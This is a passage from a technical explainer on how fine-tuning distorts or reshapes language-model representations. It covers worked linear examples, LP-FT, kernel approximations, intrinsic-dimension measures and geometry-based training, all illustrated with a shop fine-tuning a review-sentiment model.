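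A direct test would be to subtract the pretrained vectors from the fine-tuned ones, separately for trained and untrained classes, and compare the sizes and directions of the differences. The shop can do the same with its reviews and unrelated texts.

### Separating the changes in practice

Both models receive the same held-out reviews and unrelated texts in the same prompt format, and activations are taken at the same layer and token. For each input $i$, the change is $\delta_i = y_i - x_i$, where $y_i$ is the fine-tuned model's activation and $x_i$ is the base model's.

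1. **Subtract the mean difference.** Compute the average difference $\bar\delta$ over the reviews. The total drift splits exactly into a shared part and a remainder:

$$\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 = n\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert\delta_i - \bar\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term divided by the total is the share of the drift that comes from a common shift. Repeating the calculation on the unrelated texts gives a second average difference to compare with the first. If the two have similar lengths and a cosine near 1, the shift extends beyond reviews. If the second is much shorter, the shift is mostly specific to the task.

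2. **Decompose the rest by singular values.** Put the vectors $\delta_i - \bar\delta$ in the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives a list of perpendicular directions with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and direction $k$ accounts for a share $\sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ of the remaining drift. If a few directions account for most of it, the change is close to low-rank. Projecting the reviews' differences onto each leading direction shows whether it moves positive and negative reviews apart. To see how the spread of the activations themselves has changed, compute the entropy of the variance for $x_i$ and for $y_i$.

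3. **Compare distances within and between labels.** For each model, take the average squared distance of the reviews from their own label's average (within), and the average squared distance of the label averages from the overall average, weighted by the number of reviews (between). Divide the second by the first. The ratio doesn't change if all activations become longer, so a rise means that the labels have separated relative to their spread.

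The four-point example used earlier to compare similarity measures illustrates these steps. Suppose fine-tuning triples the first coordinate, cuts the second to a third and then adds 3 to the first. The average difference is $(3, 0)$, and this shift accounts for 71% of the total drift. Of the remainder, 88% lies along the first coordinate, which separates positive from negative reviews. The ratio of between-label to within-label distances rises from 0.81 to about 66. This increase comes entirely from the remaining 29% of the drift, because the shift moves every point equally and so does not separate the labels.

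Small samples distort the second step most. With 100 reviews, the centred differences can span at most 99 directions, so the change can look lower-rank than it is. The shop can find the leading directions on half of the reviews and measure how much of the drift they explain on the other half, where directions that reflect only noise will explain little. A second training run with a different seed shows which directions depend on chance.

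The third step also works with labels that were not used in training. The shop could label reviews as being about kettles or toasters, then compute the ratio for product type in both models. If that ratio falls while the ratio for sentiment rises, training has moved reviews closer together that another task may need to tell apart, as training on part-of-speech tagging did with prepositions.

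## Why a small training set distorts features, and the cost on shifted data

A few hundred training examples cover only some of the ways inputs can vary. This limited coverage causes feature distortion, which Kumar and colleagues say explains fine-tuning's lower accuracy on shifted data. They derived the effect in a model simple enough to solve by hand, and much of the later theory builds on their result.

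### Which features training can change

The model is $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, which play the part of the activation, and the head $v$ turns the features into one prediction. With $n$ training examples and squared error, the loss and its gradient with respect to $B$ are

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v^\top B x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla_B L = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v^\top B x_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

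(The paper prints the gradient with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect the argument.) Multiplying the gradient by a new input $u$ shows how a training step changes the features of $u$. Every term of the product contains $x_i^\top u$, which is zero when $u$ is perpendicular to $x_i$. If $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, training never changes its features $Bu$.

The head has no such restriction, because the model applies the same $v$ to every input. When fine-tuning adjusts $v$ to the changed features of the training inputs, it also changes the predictions for inputs whose features stayed the same.

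The size of the training set matters because $n$ examples span at most $n$ directions. If the shop represented each review as one vector of 1,152 numbers and passed it to a single linear layer, training on 500 reviews could not change that layer's output along at least 652 directions. The limit is looser in a transformer because the gradient for a weight matrix sums contributions from individual tokens. The 20,000 tokens in 500 reviews could together span all 1,152 directions, though some directions would still get far less training than others.

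### A worked example

Suppose the true rule is $y = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$ and pretraining has found the feature $b = (0.8, 0.6)$. There is only one feature, so the head is a single number, and its correct value is 1. The training set contains one input, $(1, 0)$, with target 0.8. The shifted test input is $(0, 1)$, with target 0.6.

A linear probe keeps $b$ and solves $0.8v = 0.8$. This gives $v = 1$ and recovers the true rule.

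Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, while $b_2$ stays at 0.6 because the second coordinate of the training input is zero. With infinitely small training steps, known as gradient flow, the changes are

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 0.8)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 0.8)\,v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal. So $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ always change by the same amount, and $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value. Training ends when $vb_1 = 0.8$, and these two conditions determine where it ends:

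| Method | Final head | Final feature | Final rule | Error on $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.00 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0 |
| Fine-tuning from a head of 0 | 0.74 | (1.09, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuning from a head of 3 | 2.90 | (0.28, 0.60) | (0.80, 1.74) | 1.14 |
| Fine-tuning from the probe's head | 1.00 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0 |

All four solutions fit the training example perfectly. Retraining the head can't repair the runs where it started at 0 and 3, because multiplying the feature by one number doesn't restore the ratio between its two parts. Stopping early doesn't help either, because the head rises from 0 to 0.74 in one run and falls from 3 to 2.90 in the other, so neither run passes through the correct value of 1. Starting from the probe's head works because the training error is already zero, so training changes neither the head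 nor the feature.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of features. They assume linear layers, squared error, gradient flow and a true rule of the same form as the model. The training inputs must leave more than $k$ directions uncovered, and the shifted inputs must vary in those directions too. The pretrained features must respond at least partly to the uncovered directions. Then, at every moment of training,

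$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the average squared error on shifted data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in their least variable direction. The angle $\theta$ is small when the pretrained features overlap strongly with the uncovered directions. The true rule is $w_\star$, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ compares the starting head $v_0$ with the correct head $v_\star$.

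To meet the condition on uncovered directions, the worked example needs a third input coordinate that plays no role. If the shifted inputs also have unit variance in every direction, then $\cos\theta = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0$. A starting head of 0 gives $\varphi = 1$. The bound is 0.15, and the actual error is 0.158.

The bound can also be uninformative. A starting head of −1 gives $\varphi = 0$ and a bound of zero, yet training ends at the rule $(0.80, -0.60)$, which has the wrong sign for the second coordinate. Poor pretrained features also weaken the bound, because it subtracts $\epsilon$. When the pretrained features are close to ideal, Kumar and colleagues show that a probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. When the features have some error, fine-tuning is better in-distribution because, unlike a probe, it can adjust them to fit the training data.

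### Ten shifted image datasets

Kumar and colleagues then tested deep networks on real images, with training sets of about 20,000 to over a million images. In one benchmark, they trained the models on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects. In another, they trained the models on satellite images of North America and tested them on satellite images of Africa and Europe. They chose the learning rates using only in-distribution data.

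| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three benchmarks account for most of the average seven-point gap between fine-tuning and probing on shifted data. Fine-tuning trailed by 24 points on the sketch benchmark and by 18 on each of two difficult variants of ImageNet. On the other seven benchmarks, the probe was ahead by only 1.2 points on average. The typical gap is therefore smaller than the overall average, but individual gaps can be very large.

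Overfitting late in training doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test data itself, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, still behind the probe's 67.1%.

The cases where fine-tuning beat the probe on shifted data fit the theory's conditions. Fine-tuning won by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, which was collected in nearly the same way as the training images, and by 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, another close copy of its training set. Feature quality also mattered. In a test on animal photographs, the probe beat fine-tuning on shifted data by 82% to 78%. When the researchers replaced the pretrained model with an earlier one whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, fine-tuning won by 71% to 66%.

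The evidence on the features themselves is weaker. On the same animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction and well outside the error margin, but it is small. The linear model predicts no movement for inputs perpendicular to the training data, yet the features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of in-distribution images, presumably because a brown bear in a test photograph shares most of its visual properties with the black bears used in training. The measurement doesn't show that this small difference caused the loss of accuracy.

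### Probing before fine-tuning

The worked example suggests a remedy, which is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole model from the probe's head. Kumar and colleagues call this LP-FT. It had the best average on both kinds of data, and it moved the features of the animal photographs about 17 to 19 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. (Other remedies, such as averaging the base and fine-tuned weights, come up later among the training methods.)

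The proof that LP-FT is safe assumes perfect pretrained features. With imperfect ones, the probe can't fit the training data exactly, so fine-tuning still changes the features. Suppose the true rule is $(1, 1, 1)$, but the pretrained feature is $(1, 0.5, 1)$. The training inputs are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, each with target 1, and the test input is $(0, 0, 1)$, whose correct output is also 1. The probe learns a head of 1.2 and predicts 1.20 on the test input. Fine-tuning from that head gives 1.23, while fine-tuning from a head of zero gives 0.96, the closest of the three to the correct output. The error in the feature and the error from fine-tuning happen to cancel here. Kumar and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely, but their theory doesn't exclude it.

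Later experiments with image-text models are less favourable to LP-FT. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports results for three of them, with accuracy on shifted data averaged over four test sets:

| | In-distribution: probe | In-distribution: LP-FT | Shifted: probe | Shifted: LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 74.7% | 78.9% | 45.0% | 44.9% |
| Model 2 | 78.6% | 82.1% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| Model 3 | 83.0% | 84.5% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

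LP-FT was better in-distribution every time but never better on shifted data. The most accurate model lost the most from the extra fine-tuning. This is consistent with fine-tuning doing more damage when the pretrained features are better, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain how LP-FT can fail. In their setting, the new task needs all $m$ features from pretraining plus a new one. The probe can use only the old features, so it gives them the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the new feature, the head has to readjust and the old features shift along with it, so LP-FT only delays the distortion.

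A simulation used 20 old features, inputs of 500 numbers and 4,000 training examples. Distortion was measured as the error that remained after retraining the head on the original pretraining task. LP-FT distorted the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the layer below caused almost no distortion and still learned the new feature, though it needed more passes through the data.

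Boursier and Flammarion also prove that, if the head adapts instantly, the number of examples needed grows with the input size $d$ but not with the number of old features. If the model had to learn everything from scratch, the number would grow with $m \times d$. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and orthogonal features, and the result may not hold in deep networks. On the animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT beat a higher learning rate for the head.

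### Language models with a new head

In all of these experiments, fine-tuning starts with either a new head or one that has just been trained by probing. Some language-model studies use the same design, and their evidence for distortion is mixed.

Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, used a sentiment task close to the shop's. They gave GPT-2 a new, randomly initialised head and fine-tuned it on 20,000 tweets with labels inferred from emoticons. The fine-tuned model scored 84.1% on 359 hand-labelled tweets. A linear probe on the original model scored 86.3%, but it was trained on 300 of those hand-labelled tweets and tested on only the other 59. Unlike the fine-tuned model, the probe had training data from the same source as its test data, so the comparison is weak evidence about distortion.

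The same study includes a fairer comparison. Vargas and colleagues discarded the fine-tuned model's head and trained a new probe on the same number of hand-labelled tweets. It scored 84.7%, 1.6 points below the probe on the untouched model. The standard errors are 1.2 and 0.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Fine-tuning on the emoticon labels didn't clearly damage the features for sentiment, but it didn't improve them either.

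### Language models that keep their output layer

The shop's model answers "positive" or "negative" through the same output layer it used in pretraining, not through a randomly initialized head. If the base model already gets most reviews right, that layer starts close to where it needs to be. Kumar and colleagues suggest something similar for CLIP, which can start fine-tuning from a head built from text descriptions of the classes.

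Many LoRA runs also freeze the output layer, which changes the linear theory's prediction. Suppose the feature in the first worked example is $(0.8, 0.6)$ again, but the head is frozen at 1.2. The base model's rule is then $(0.96, 0.72)$. Fine-tuning can correct the first number to 0.80 only by changing $b_1$, so the prediction for the shifted input stays at 0.72. A probe would correct both numbers. With a frozen head, the theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning misses an improvement on shifted data but doesn't reduce accuracy below the zero-shot baseline.

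A deep network can still do worse than that, because each layer depends on the output of the layers below it, much as a head does. If LoRA changes several layers at once, the later ones can adapt to the altered activations for the training reviews and process those for other texts incorrectly. Measuring distances between activations doesn't show whether this happens. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) concludes from experiments with rotated activations that geometry and behaviour can vary independently.

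### The kernel view

A more general way to analyse fine-tuning is to assume that the weights move only a little. The model's output is then close to a straight-line approximation around the base weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x; \theta_0)$ lists how strongly the output for $x$ responds to each weight. It doesn't change during training, so the approximation is a linear model that uses the gradient as a fixed set of features. The similarity of two inputs in this model is the neural tangent kernel, $K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x'; \theta_0)$, which determines how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In this literature, "fixed features" means fixed gradients, though the activations can still change.

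For the one-feature model, the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = (b \cdot x)(b \cdot x') + v^2\,(x \cdot x')$$

The first term comes from training the head and compares the inputs by their pretrained features. The second comes from training $b$ and is zero for perpendicular inputs. With a starting head of 3, the kernel predicts a final output of 1.72 for the shifted input, close to the exact 1.74. With a starting head of 0, it predicts 0.60, the same as the probe, but the exact result is 0.44. The kernel prediction includes none of the distortion in the second case because it keeps $v$ at its starting value of zero, while the real training increases $v$.

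In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether the kernel approximation holds for RoBERTa on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They added a prompt such as "It was ___" to each input and compared the model's scores for filling the blank with words such as "great" and "terrible", so the pretrained output layer served as the head. The kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On film-review sentiment with 16 examples per label, fine-tuning scored 89.0% and the kernel 88.3%.

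Malladi and colleagues also checked two properties directly, because similar accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning works like the kernel. For a task to pass, the straight-line approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to be similar before and after. Eight tasks passed consistently. The thresholds are lenient, since a task could pass with almost half of the improvement unexplained.

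Without a prompt, and with a new head in place of the pretrained output layer, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. Random starting values can't explain the larger gap, because the new heads started from a trained probe. The kernel also fell well behind when the prompt suited the task poorly. For classifying questions by type, the prompt added only a colon, and with 16 examples per label the kernel reached 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

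Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide networks. If the pretrained model can almost solve the prompted task, it needs only small changes, and fine-tuning follows the kernel. This gives the shop a reason to find a prompt that works well before training. However, the tests used a model with 125 million parameters and did not examine shifted data. The theory also implies that LoRA follows nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if its rank is high enough, so low rank alone may not prevent distortion.

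### How far the approximation holds

Fine-tuning doesn't always stay within the range where the kernel is accurate. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to keep it there with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$ on distance from the base weights. They prove that the penalty limits how far the fine-tuned model can depart from its straight-line approximation, then test it on RoBERTa with LoRA:

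| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight distance, grammar | KL from the linear model | Accuracy | Weight distance, sentiment | KL from the linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

On the grammar task, stronger penalties brought the model closer to the linear one, with no real downside until the penalty reached 50. The sentiment results support the method less well. A penalty of 1 reduced the weight distance by almost 80%, but the predictions were no closer to those of the linear model. The divergence of 0.54 is also large for two labels, roughly what results when one model gives a label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4. The linear model therefore does not predict individual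 outputs well on this task, even though fine-tuning started from a capable pretrained model.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, use the kernel to predict how far the final activations move. For one pass through the data, the change for an input $x$ is

$$\phi_{\text{after}}(x) - \phi_{\text{before}}(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i$$

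Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ is the starting head, and $\Theta$ is the kernel for the activations. The error vector $\delta_i$ is the correct label minus the predicted probabilities for example $i$. Probing first makes these errors smaller. It also makes the head larger, so the activations need to move less to correct the same error in the scores. In the worked example, the head started at 3 with an error of 1.6, and the feature moved by 0.52, close to $1.6/3$.

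On RTE, a set of sentence pairs like MultiNLI, probing raised the size of RoBERTa's head from 0.78 to 31.0. LoRA then moved the activations by 4.63, compared with 10.6 without probing. Manually enlarging the starting head also reduced the movement almost every time, which supports the explanation. Part of the difference could still come from the learning rate, which Tomihari and Sato say is usually lower after probing.

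Small movement doesn't guarantee good predictions. With a head of 3, the feature moved to fit the training input, but the prediction for the shifted input hardly improved, from 1.80 to 1.74. In RoBERTa, Tomihari and Sato found that LP-FT was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both in-distribution and shifted data, so the larger head didn't hurt accuracy there. It increased the largest errors in the predicted probabilities, but rescaling the scores after training mostly corrected this.

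These formulas assume one pass through the data and nearly constant gradients. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the theory to pretrained layers with a random new head, a combination that earlier kernel results didn't directly cover. The extended theory still assumes a very wide network.

### When fine-tuning should change the features

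Keeping the pretrained features helps only if they suit the new task. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) points out that full fine-tuning, unlike a probe, can add directions that the pretrained representation lacks. It also predicts that when the new head starts small, the head will do most of the adapting and the lower layers will change little. In the worked example, a head starting at zero changed by 0.74. The feature changed by 0.29, which was still enough to distort the rule.

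The balance between reusing old features and learning new ones is the subject of Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They study a network that multiplies each input coordinate by a product of two weights, one per layer. Many solutions fit the training data, and they derive which one fine-tuning selects. How readily it uses coordinate $j$ grows with

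$$k_j = \left(2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_j/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2\right)^2$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coordinate's weight after pretraining, $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, $\lambda$ describes how that scale was divided between the two layers, and $\gamma$ is the size of the new head. Coordinates that mattered in pretraining have a larger $\beta_j$, so fine-tuning uses them more readily. If $\gamma$ is very large, it outweighs the other quantities and the influence of pretraining disappears.

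Anguita and colleagues distinguish four cases, three of them extremes. In the first, fine-tuning picks out a few useful features but ignores pretraining. In the second and third, it spreads its weight over many features, with pretraining's influence in one case and without it in the other. In the fourth, which lies between these extremes, fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features and continues to refine them. This case is the best of the four when the new task uses a subset of those features. Starting the earlier layer with smaller weights before pretraining makes it more likely. The shop can't change those starting weights in a downloaded model, but it can choose the size of a new head. The researchers found that the same settings also affected image networks and small transformers trained on arithmetic, but they did not test large pretrained language models.

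The kernel of the one-feature model suggests how their result can be consistent with Tomihari and Sato's finding that a larger head protects the activations, even though the two seem to conflict. When $v$ is large, the kernel's second term dominates, and that term compares raw inputs without using the pretrained feature. The feature then moves little, but it also has little influence on how the model generalises. The problem may be milder in a transformer, because the gradients of the lower weights pass through many pretrained layers and so still carry much of what the model learned in pretraining.

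Covering more directions with training data doesn't remove every risk. In Awano and Suzuki's *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the training inputs vary equally in all directions, so the data miss none. Their two-layer network has separate groups of neurons for several tasks, and standard fine-tuning on one task still makes it forget others whose feature directions are similar to the target's. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the damage comes instead from directions that the training data miss. The BERT experiments on prepositions look more like Awano and Suzuki's case, because training on parts of speech moved together words that another task had to separate. The shop would need to test for both kinds of damage, using book reviews for the missing directions and a related label, such as whether a review complains about delivery, for the similar ones.

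## Checking whether the new structure is general or fitted to the training set

Fine-tuning trains a model to separate the training examples by label, so a clear separation of those examples is weak evidence that it has learned the task. After fine-tuning, the distances between labels in BERT's representations of the training data no longer matched those for the test data. The shop therefore needs to check whether the new structure also appears for reviews the model hasn't seen, and whether it caused the model's answers to improve.

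### Dimension in small neighbourhoods

*Less is More* (2025) proposes a signal of overfitting that needs no labels. It starts from the TwoNN estimator of intrinsic dimension, which uses only the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and its distance to its nearest one. If points are spread evenly over a surface with $d$ dimensions, then

$$\ln(\text{share of points with a ratio above } m) = -d \ln m$$

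The slope of a line fitted to the observed ratios gives the number of dimensions, $d$. The median ratio is 1.07 when $d$ is ten and 1.10 when it is seven.

The researchers sampled 60,000 tokens from about 7,000 texts and took their last-layer activations. To make the estimate local, they applied TwoNN separately to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token, then averaged the results.

Researchers trained RoBERTa to fill in masked words in 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues. On held-out dialogues, the local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations, but on Reddit comments and Wikipedia it hardly changed (0.08 and 0.10). The fall was similar on the training, validation and test dialogues, so the model had adapted to the source and not just to individual examples. Comparing the dimension on training and test data therefore can't reveal memorisation. The effect on other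 texts isn't always so small. Training a version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia lowered the dimension there but raised it on the dialogues and Reddit comments.

The proposed sign of overfitting is a change of direction during training:

| Training run | Local dimension | Performance on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, classifying emotions | 9.94 before training, 7.25 after one pass, then up to about 8 | Loss worsens after the first pass, but macro-F1 rises until about the third |
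| RoBERTa, tracking what a user wants in a dialogue | Falls, then levels off after about 25,000 batches | Loss is lowest at 7,500 batches, but accuracy rises until about 25,000 |
| Small transformer, modular addition, 10% or 15% of all sums | Rises, then stays flat | Accuracy stays low |
| Same transformer, larger share of sums | Rises, then falls | Accuracy rises as the dimension falls |

In the emotion task, the dimension changed direction at the same time as the validation loss, and stopping training at that point would have meant lower accuracy on the rarer emotions. In the dialogue task, the dimension followed accuracy, while the validation loss was misleading. The shop couldn't know in advance which of these two tasks its own run would resemble. In the addition task, the dimension fell at the same time as accuracy on new sums improved, so the fall gave little advance warning. That network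 also started from random weights rather than pretrained ones.

Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, used training sets closer to the shop's. They trained LoRA adapters for two Llama models on 1,000 examples from each of eight datasets, and applied TwoNN to the last-token activations of all prompts together. The dimension sometimes fell early and then generally rose over 15 passes. The models tended to overfit after about four passes, so the late rise fits the pattern in the emotion task. But the dimension didn't reliably track validation accuracy. If it rises, the shop has a reason to check its labelled held-out reviews, which remain the better test.

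### Why fine-tuning raises the dimension in some studies

Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the mid-layer dimension of Llama 3 8B, from 14 to 21. The studies measured different things:

| | *Less is More* | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 60,000 tokens from all positions | Last token of 9,181 prompts | Last token of 5,000 prompts |
| Neighbours compared | 1st and 2nd, within groups of 128 | 16th and 32nd | 1st and 2nd |
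| Layers | Mainly the last | Peak near the middle | Average over all layers |
| Effect of fine-tuning | Falls on the training source | Rises | Sometimes falls, then generally rises |

The choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, because the fall in RoBERTa appeared at every layer. The choice of tokens probably matters more. When the sample includes every token, a point's neighbours are often the same word in similar sentences, and training on dialogues may make those activations vary less. When it includes only the last token, the neighbours come from other questions, and fine-tuning may spread their activations out.

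A second conflict is harder to explain. Janapati and Ji found a lower dimension after fine-tuning than with few-shot prompts, while Doimo and colleagues found a higher one, although both used the last token and tested Llama 3 8B on MMLU. They used different estimators, which may explain the conflict. Distances to the closest neighbours are the most sensitive to small random differences, and in *Less is More* adding a little noise to RoBERTa's activations raised the estimated dimension by more than one. The prompts may also have contributed, because Doimo and colleagues drew their examples from a pool of five per subject, while Janapati and Ji drew theirs at random from 1,000, which adds variation between prompts. Running both estimators on the same activations would separate these explanations.

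The shop should compare its fine-tuned model only with its own base model, using the same sample size and estimator. Its reviews contain 20,000 tokens, which is enough to try the local version, but with only 500 last tokens, neighbourhoods of 128 would not be very local.

### Training on the geometry itself

These measurements don't show whether better geometry causes better performance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on its internal geometry instead of its answers. The training used questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model can answer these by adding the offset to the month's number (here, 4 + 6) and converting the sum back to a month.

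Earlier research had found that the model represents such numbers as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position. Todd and colleagues first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the correct answers to only the 210 questions with sums up to 24. Accuracy on all 1,074 questions, with sums up to 96, rose from 36.3% to 71.9%. The circles for the sum also became sharper.

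They then trained a second adapter, on the same questions, with a loss that contained no answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \frac{\lVert \hat\mu_v - \mu_v \rVert^2}{r_0^2} + \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} - \tau\right)^2$$

Here $V$ is the number of values, $\hat\mu_v$ is the average position of the activations for the value $v$, $\mu_v$ is its ideal position on the circle, and $r_0$ is the original spread of the averages. The last term keeps the activations for each value from collapsing to a point by holding their spread $\sigma$ near $\tau$ times the original spread $\sigma_0$. The loss covered circles at layer 18 for the starting month and the offset. Computing the loss requires both numbers for every question, and together they determine the answer, so the training still had indirect access to the labels.

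| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 36.3% |
| Trained on answers | 71.9% |
| Trained on circles | 73.3% |
| Trained on circles with shuffled positions | 10.2% |
| Trained on circles in random directions | 28.4% |
| Base model with the improved circles patched in | 37.3% |
| Base model with the 16 most changed directions patched in | 65.5% (from answer training), 68.9% (from circle training) |
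| Base model with 16 random directions patched in | 36.5% |

The two failed training controls show that the particular circles mattered. The totals of 71.9% and 73.3% come from the best settings for each method. When the researchers chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. Circle training carried over better to distant sums, averaging 47.3% on sums from 37 to 96 across 85 matched settings, compared with 35.8% for answer training and 25.6% for the base model. Answer training fixed almost every error in the training range, but the improvement often extended only one 12-month cycle beyond that range.

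### Patching the changes into the base model

The last three rows of the table come from activation patching. For each question, the researchers replaced the base model's layer-18 activation along chosen directions with the fine-tuned model's, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Minder and colleagues had done the reverse, replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the shared shift with the base model's.

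Patching in the improved circles for month and offset did almost nothing, even though training on those circles had doubled accuracy. To find the directions that mattered, Todd and colleagues subtracted the base activations from the fine-tuned ones and took the 16 leading singular directions. Patching these recovered 82% of the gain from answer training and 88% of the gain from circle training. (The paper's figures of 91% and 94% are shares of total accuracy, which include what the base model already got right.)

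These directions mainly carry the sum. Replacing each question's values along them with the average for all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5% to 62.9%, while using the average for questions with the same offset gave at most 38.5%. Adjusting the circles for month and offset apparently led the network to compute a better sum, which it stored elsewhere.

The random-direction control is weak because sixteen random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.4% of the squared difference between two activations, so patching them barely changes anything. A better control is to patch in values from a different question. Values from a question with the same sum gave 56.4% to 59.8%, while values from one with only the same offset gave less than 20%. The directions were also chosen using all 1,074 questions, including those in the test. Choosing them on the training questions and patching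 the rest would show whether the directions generalise.

A second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width, shows that tidier geometry doesn't guarantee better performance. The model tracks the number of characters along a helix. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the base model, 73% after training on line breaks and 93% after training on the helix. But line-break training reduced the average error more, from 13.5 characters to 4.6, while helix training reduced it to 7.3. Patching either improved helix into the base model reduced the error only to 12.9.

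Training a model on the geometry of its representations can therefore improve its performance on a task, but the geometry a researcher measures may not be the part that causes the improvement. If the shop's positive and negative reviews form cleaner clusters, the shop still has to test whether the model's answers depend on those clusters.

### When inference and geometry improve together

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied a task in which the model sees one of four nonsense words, chooses left or right, and learns the outcome. From time to time, all the correct choices reverse without warning. A model that infers the reversal from its first error can immediately switch its choice for the other words, while one that only memorises word-choice pairs has to relearn each word.

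They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after such an error. LoRA training on examples of the task raised the share of these sessions from 16.2% to 76.1%. Two measures of geometry also rose:

- Cross-condition generalisation rose from 0.591 to 0.666. This is the accuracy of a linear classifier that learns to tell the two contexts apart on some combinations of response and outcome and is then tested on others.
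- The parallelism score rose from 0.481 to 0.638. This is the average cosine between the directions that lead from one context to the other under different conditions.

The training, validation and test data used different nonsense words and sessions, so the model hadn't simply memorised them. But all three sets followed the same rules, so a test in which only some of the choices reverse would be needed to show whether the model had learned something broader.

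Inference and geometry strengthened together, which, as Zeng and Wang reasoned, is more direct evidence of an association between them, but several explanations fit. Cleaner geometry may improve inference, learning to infer may produce cleaner geometry, or training may improve both separately. The comparison has only two points, before and after training, so anything else that training increases would also rise with inference. The accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier for context also rose, from 0.750 to 0.869, so the contexts may simply have become easier to tell apart. The comparison could still have counted against the theory if inference had improved while the geometry stayed the same, because cleaner geometry would then not have been necessary.

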